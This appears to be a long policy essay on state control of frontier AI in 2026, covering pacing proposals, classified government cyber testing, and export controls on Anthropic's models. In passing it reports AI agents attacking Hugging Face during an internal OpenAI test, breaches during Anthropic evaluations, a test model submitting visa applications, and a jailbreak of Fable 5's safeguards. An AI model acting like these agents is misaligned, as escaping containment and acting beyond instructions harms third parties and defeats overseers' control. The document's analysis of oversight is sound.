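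Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that help recruitment and cost little, but it is harder to see it working for a long delay. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to race towards more powerful AI to lead on safety, which drives its rivals to race too. He adds that the labs have not given outside evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

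Voluntary restraint is real but unreliable, so premise 2 holds in that sense, but it does not by itself justify state control. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies to slow down are "legally challenging" and would need government support. If the problem is that no company can safely stop while its rivals continue, a government could allow them to make such an agreement and then enforce it, without deciding which models are safe.

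### Authority, knowledge and legitimacy

Unlike a company, the state can make every developer within its borders stop work on the same day and demand records that developers would rather keep private. Its intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers and spies that no company does.

However, developers hold most of the knowledge about their models. Even the independent account of the Hugging Face attack came from private researchers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three of them worked on OpenAI's premises for six days at the company's invitation. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between July 7 and 13. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A company can refuse to give a non-profit organisation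 such access, but it could not refuse a regulator with the legal power to require it.

One possible reply to the objection that officials understand too little about AI is that the state can compel compliance and hire the expertise it lacks. Amodei's June essay allows for either a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration or private evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects.

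Officials can still misinterpret what experts tell them. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the aviation agency. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin was 98 per cent certain they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK found more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft.

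Supporters and opponents of binding AI rules can both claim to speak for the public. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. But legitimacy is supposed to come from elections, and President Trump, who opposes binding rules, has an electoral mandate.

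Legitimacy also depends on procedure. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models offline in June, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that Washington had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown "felt around the world". He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want a law that requires developers to be able to throttle or shut off their most powerful models. Rozenshtein called the Commerce letter "standardless". Neither man concludes that the state should stay out, and both want Congress to write the procedure before the next emergency. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for a state that acts under published law.

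### What control could contain

A power to block releases would not have prevented the July attack. The agents were OpenAI's own, and they were taking an internal test, led by an unreleased research prototype. Anthropic's three breaches also happened during evaluations. To contain that kind of failure, a government would need authority over training and testing, well before a product is released.

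Amodei's proposals during 2026 reflect this, as each took outside oversight further into the companies. In June he wanted mandatory third-party testing above a threshold of computing power, and a government power to "block or deter deployment". In September he proposed embedding evaluators in each company, with access similar to an employee's, to check the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November his principles for legislation included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

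Controls also apply only within a country's borders, and they become less effective as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. This definition allows for the first limit, since a country can successfully pace its own developers while a foreign one carries on.

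### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should aim for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than containment through "nonproliferation". They use that term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models, and bans on releasing weights.

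Critics doubt that nonproliferation can work. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and rich organisations and states can afford the training. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else, including criminals, who ignore licences. A government that wanted to keep a given ability scarce would have to monitor more and more computers as training became cheaper, and would need almost every other government to do the same.

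Some critics of restricting advanced AI also think that restrictions make society more fragile. Restrictions leave fewer suppliers, so more products depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. If someone leaks the weights of a restricted model, a country that relied on keeping it secret has no other defence. When only a few companies hold the best models, only their staff can study them closely.

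Their third point is that defences against misuse often belong outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, because the difference is in how the person uses the text. Email filters and web browsers have more of the context, so they can stop the fraud more easily. In biology, the companies that synthesise DNA can check what their customers order. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same automated tools as attackers to find the flaws in their own software first. These measures also help against attackers who use no AI, so the money is well spent even if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

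The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published after the release of Anthropic's Mythos, applies similar reasoning to American policy. It warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while diverting money and attention from upgrading vulnerable cyber infrastructure.

The cyber incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the victim's defences did better than the developer's monitoring. But the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Resilience is evidently uneven, so a government cannot assume a small hospital will defend itself as well as a technology company.

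Time is a bigger difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions room to adapt. But Amodei, describing a matter of months, writes that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". If attackers get a new ability before the owners of old systems can repair them, resilience will not protect those systems in time. Letting defenders use a new model before everyone else can give them a head start, but it also restricts access. For cyberattacks, then, resilience and restricted access work better together, with short restrictions that give people time to make repairs.

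The resilience argument is less persuasive about the other dangers in premise 1. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. It must also be easier to contain an agent in one developer's data centre during a test than to strengthen every system it might attack if it escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that control is a poor substitute for resilience, but not that resilience makes control unnecessary.

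### The cost of the state's errors and abuses

Premise 5 is a comparison, and a little algebra makes its weak point visible. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without state control, *q* the probability with it, *H* the harm that a catastrophe would do, and *C* the expected cost of the state's errors and abuses. Control is worth having if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

Suppose the harm is $500 billion, within the range Amodei gives for his botnet, and that control cuts its probability from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. (The percentages are only for illustration.) Control is then worth up to 0.04 × $500 billion = $20 billion. A government could easily do that much damage with a badly designed licence. But if *H* is human extinction, the left side becomes so large that it seems to justify almost any measure, including ones nobody should accept.

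That second result ought to make people doubt the calculation, which mistakenly treats *C* as an ordinary loss. A state with sole command of powerful AI might also do something irreversible. Amodei's June essay describes automated drone armies that would obey unlawful orders and surveillance that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely hold such a technology alone. Because catastrophe is possible on both sides of the inequality, the size of *H* no longer settles whether state control is justified, and the answer depends on the form of control.

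Under the essay's proposal, the government could therefore block a model only over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those three risks. The proposal also includes third-party assessment and protection against favouritism.

Amodei published this on June 10, and the Commerce Department's order reached his company two days later with none of these protections. Critics can reasonably object that a government given the power may ignore the conditions. The best reply is that officials found a way to shut the models down without a new law, so a statute with conditions would restrain them more than the present arrangement does. Dividing power between Washington and the states might also help. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework that accompanied the essay, would let federal law displace state law only on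 specific safety functions. By November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

Economic costs belong in *C* too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposal to letting the makers of branded drugs design an approval process so onerous that no generic could enter the market. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also argues that Anthropic's talk of safety reinforces its market position. Anthropic usually responds that the laws it supports exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, apply some provisions only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that this spares them the burden. Their objection is a good reason to have the threshold drafted carefully, and by someone other than the leading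 developers. It doesn't bear on whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a warning even when the warning is true.

### Safety, rivalry and democratic accountability

People reach the conclusion that the state should take charge of AI from three quite different concerns, and they would use the power differently.

People concerned with safety want the state to be able to slow development. Wiblin wants a slower race while models are around the human level, so that companies have time to test them and check the models' work. Amodei used to think a pause was pointless because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want a halt, and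 in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Several others in the industry have moved in this direction. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on September 9, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei published his essay on pacing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI company employees had also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing. This is a more modest request than a slowdown, because it would create the means to pace development and leave the decision to use them for later.

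Those concerned with rivalry want the state to help its own developers win. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* interprets this as an argument that speed is itself a safeguard. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In this version of the argument, the harm in premise 1 is a hostile state with better AI. Premise 2 is also reversed, because a government that wants to win worries that its developers will fall behind or let rivals copy their work, and has little reason to complain that they move too fast.

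The first two concerns therefore both support state power, but one is a reason to slow AI development and the other a reason to speed it up. A licensing office created to delay dangerous models could, under a different president, approve every model at once and focus on keeping foreigners out. Amodei tries to reconcile the two concerns by proposing that the United States use its lead to slow down. With a one-year lead, it could do so for almost a year without being overtaken, and tighter controls on chips, theft and distillation would lengthen that lead. The reasoning is sound only if someone can measure the lead and Washington agrees to use it up. The plan also makes its final step, coordination with China, harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

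The third concern, democratic accountability, rests on the premise that private companies should not hold this much power over the public, however well they behave. This premise does not depend on a view about speed. The Common Dreams essay would forbid developers to sell shares to the public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, an enforceable power to pause training that no supply contract could override, and funds to compensate victims. The essay also warns that no administration should use the licence to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. It answers the objection that China would race ahead by arguing that rivals negotiated nuclear inspections during the Cold War, and that inspectors could start with the few factories that make advanced chips. Trump has rejected cooperation of that kind, saying after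 he met President Xi in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

His opposition matters because he can veto any bill. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Even if every Democrat supported a strong AI law, an override would need up to 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin guesses that Congress will not find those votes without another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face.

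## Government testing of models before release

No federal law requires American developers to show the government a model before releasing it, so officials depend on their cooperation. The present arrangements took shape after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected partners.

### Anthropic's restricted release

A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws. Anthropic gives this as its reason in *Project Glasswing* for letting defenders use Mythos Preview first. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic says the model had already found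 thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

This was a private company's decision, but it had public consequences. JPMorgan Chase could start using the new model to look for flaws, while a bank outside the programme had to wait. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two versions of its model on June 9. The public got Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current public and restricted versions are the same underlying model.

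Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the restricted version through Anthropic's verification programmes. Its price has fallen since April from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), so getting approved is probably a bigger obstacle than cost for many organisations.

### The British test of Mythos Preview

A company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising it, so an outside check was valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published one, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

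Such exercises test single skills, whereas a real attack strings many steps together. The institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

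Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the technology that runs physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial controls. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts in May and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that simulation before.

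The simulations were also easier than many real targets. They had no active defenders and little of the usual defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but that nobody could yet say how well it would do against good defences.

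Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This counts against the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. It is weaker evidence that such capabilities are harmless, because safeguards or attackers' slowness to use the model could also explain the lack of a catastrophe.

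Rapid progress complicates any government's attempt to set a capability threshold. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster rate, though the institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Doubling every 4.7 months means growing almost sixfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9). A threshold that only one or two models pass today could soon cover most new models.

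### The June order, step by step

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created an American testing process. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design it. The work fell to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Section 3 lays out this sequence:

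1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building meets the designation.
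4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order leaves gaps at several of these steps. In the second step, "such a determination" seems to refer to the threshold, and the order does not separately name an official to apply that threshold to a particular model. Most readers assume that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold.

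The 30 days end with the release to partners, not the public release. The order does not specify how long access should stay limited to partners or what should happen if the government's tests go badly. Officials can advise a developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it.

The threshold also covers only cyber skills. A model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a pathogen would fall below it, although the 2023 definition included biological weapons among the dangers. It is unclear how officials would treat Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model sold with and without some of its safeguards.

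Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing of publication as well as release, so officials cannot use section 3 to make a researcher seek permission for a paper that describes a new model. But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5(a) preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. This did not breach the text of section 3(c), though it may have gone against its spirit.

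The order never mentions CAISI, the civilian body that had already tested frontier models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the order mentions NIST's director only as someone through whom officials consult the commerce secretary. The three testing bodies therefore have quite different roles. UK AISI tests models by agreement and publishes some results. CAISI has experience testing models and their safeguards, and it writes voluntary guidance. The NSA controls the classified designation.

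Section 2(d) sets up a clearinghouse, also voluntary, in which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

### The May draft

Politico published a leaked draft of the order on May 22, and the signed text is nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model, and the signed order reduced this to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

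CBS News reported that Trump had called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The shorter period partly addresses that concern. Thirty days should be enough to run a fixed benchmark many times, but it leaves less time to search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

### The confidential framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The order had told officials to design it "with AI developers", but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before a briefing on August 4. Officials may still have consulted the companies while designing the framework, since people expected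 it to resemble the evaluations already under way.

Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results, or even disclose whether a company took part, CBS News reported on September 10. The week before, Sam Altman of OpenAI had volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, and called the process "productive". The public knows that Astra was reviewed, but not what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

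The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has written to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on September 3 that federal agencies also face a lawsuit amid allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption. There is no public evidence of corruption, but a confidential process makes such allegations hard to disprove.

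### What outsiders can learn or contest

Under the order, officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered, though perhaps not where the threshold lies. The order provides no appeal for a company that disagrees. The company can argue with the testers or withdraw, but a large one that sells to the government may hesitate to withdraw. Semafor noted that companies that officials did not brief would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

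Outside scientists can learn much less. The order allows officials to share assessments with researchers as well as developers, again "as appropriate", but nobody has a right to see them. A scientist who suspects that the benchmark overrates or underrates a certain kind of model cannot rerun it, and cannot compare its results with later events without knowing which models officials tested.

An organisation that wants early access and does not get it is in the weakest position. A regional hospital network, for instance, has no published criteria to check its application against. Because the developer and the government choose partners together, the network may not know which of them turned it down. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so the network could not sue on the basis of the order. It could apply to a company's own scheme, such as Anthropic's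 verification programmes, but the company decides whom to accept.

### The arguments over classified tests

The best reason to classify the tests is that published results could guide attackers. If the NSA showed that a model reliably broke into one kind of network but struggled with another, criminals would know which kind to attack first. Secrecy also keeps the test useful, because developers can train a model on published questions until its score means little. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a civilian NIST programme that addresses this second problem by measuring models on sequestered data, which is withheld from developers.

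These are good reasons to hide the questions, but weaker reasons to hide the method, the threshold and the names of the models tested. UK AISI published the number of steps in its simulation, the success rate, the token budget and the test's main weaknesses. Readers of its report can see that the targets had no active defenders and discount the result accordingly. People outside the process can't judge the NSA's benchmark in this way. The NSA might answer that its tests, unlike a simulated company network, draw on knowledge of real flaws and foreign hackers, but even then it could publish a summary.

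The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects to the order, which it interprets as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting software flaws, so it has its own use for a model that finds them. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a developer's model but leaves officials to write those limits.

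The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

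The proposal would put technically competent people between the developer and the NSA without revealing the tests. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the agency they were checking. Publishing criteria for partners seems the easier reform, since a list of qualifying functions would hardly help an attacker.

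### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Under the White House accord of September 29, by contrast, companies arrange their own inspection. The signatories were the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. They agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking "technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes.

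Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on October 15, which makes the deadline February 12, 2027.

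At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The second and third go beyond the cyber threshold in the June order. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty.

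On October 16, the day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, "SI control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then following someone's orders. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July seems to qualify. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their confinement, to build ways to stop them quickly, and to notify the government afterwards. The practices fill a gap in the June order, which covers release and would not have applied to that attack. CAISI helped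 write them under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

On December 3, officials and the signatories agreed to a schedule under which the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them, which is the dependence that the Federation of American Scientists wanted to avoid. CNA reported that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team and announce a process for monitoring whether its models stay out of systems they should not enter. By January 31, 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

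### Which duties are enforceable

Most of these federal duties rest on consent. The table shows who bears each one and what happens if they ignore it.

| Duty | Who bears it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the framework | Federal agencies | The president can insist; outsiders cannot sue under the order |
| Give the government early access to a covered model | Developers that choose to take part | None under the order |
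| Publish test results, or disclose participation | Nobody | No such duty exists |
| Hire auditors and adopt internal controls | The accord's six signatories | None apparent |
| Follow the ten incident practices | Developers that choose to | None |
| Refrain from breaking into other people's computers | Everyone | Prosecution under criminal law |

The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property terms. A signed agreement containing those terms might bind the government as a contract would, giving a participating developer a firmer right to enforce them. Clayton has also pointed to consumer-protection law, which could in principle be used against a signatory that advertised an audit it never had.

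The criminal law in the last row is older than the order, which only tells the attorney general to prioritize cases where someone uses AI to break into a computer. The statutes listed in the order cover computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity fraud, and they generally require knowledge or intent. So they fit a criminal who directs a model to attack a bank better than a developer whose agents attack somebody without being asked, as happened in July.

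## Export controls on access to a model

Under export law, the US government can require a company to get permission before foreigners receive its technology. The June 2 testing order does not give it that power. Whether export law allowed the June 12 order against Anthropic is unsettled, because nobody has established that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

### How export control works

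The Commerce Department controls dual-use exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS keeps a control list that assigns items to categories, each with an Export Control Classification Number. An exporter looks up an item to see whether a shipment needs a licence. Under Part 744 of the regulations, an exporter may also need a licence because of who will receive an item and how it will be used, even if the item is not on the list.

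Officials review each licence application. For the most sensitive items they start from a "presumption of denial", so the exporter has to persuade them to make an exception.

Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in Texas lets an engineer from India study a controlled chip design, this counts as an export to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects people on work and student visas.

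BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issued a public rule. The secrecy makes sense for a shipment that is about to leave, since a public rule would take months and warn the buyer. But it also prevents other companies from learning from the letter what the government considers dangerous.

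### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until 2025, export controls affected AI almost entirely through chips. On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold also used in Biden's 2023 reporting rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, officials would review licences for these weights with a presumption of denial, and the rule also covered the weights of some models produced abroad.

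Entry 4E091 would have applied to a developer that wanted to copy its weights to a data centre in another country. It would not have affected ordinary customers abroad, because hosted access does not move the weights. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the State Department and the White House, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

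Companies were due to start complying with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and the formal repeal took another eighteen months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release itself counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

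When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the control list still had an entry for model weights, 4E091, which the department had promised not to enforce. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as already gone, but its conclusion that Commerce was unlikely to have relied on the list still seems right. Enforcing 4E091 would have revived a policy that the administration had condemned, and it would have given Commerce control over the weights but not over customers' access.

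### The order of June 12 and its withdrawal

Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a false alarm. That makes its report more credible but does not show how serious the problem was.

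At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished Bloomberg's account. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

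On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Among other things, they asked which outside evaluators had taken part, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They wanted answers by June 26.

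On that date Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could choose who used it, which they could not do with a product for the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". He could also change the list of organisations at any time.

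Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic continued to discuss wider access to Mythos 5 with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

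In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Under the June 2 order, the government could only invite developers to offer such things. Anthropic describes some of the commitments as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by shutting the models down.

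### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, presented the government's case. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls when the company refused. He accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

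Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for general sale, and only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from it. Officials might therefore reasonably worry about any gap in those safeguards, even if the first person to find it did nothing very harmful.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The report also included one piece of code for exploiting a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

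The company also explained why a successful jailbreak may do little harm. It designed its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, with what it calls a safety margin, so they also block many tasks that are probably innocent. Someone who gets through only part of that margin gets harmless help, whereas a "universal" jailbreak gives access to a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

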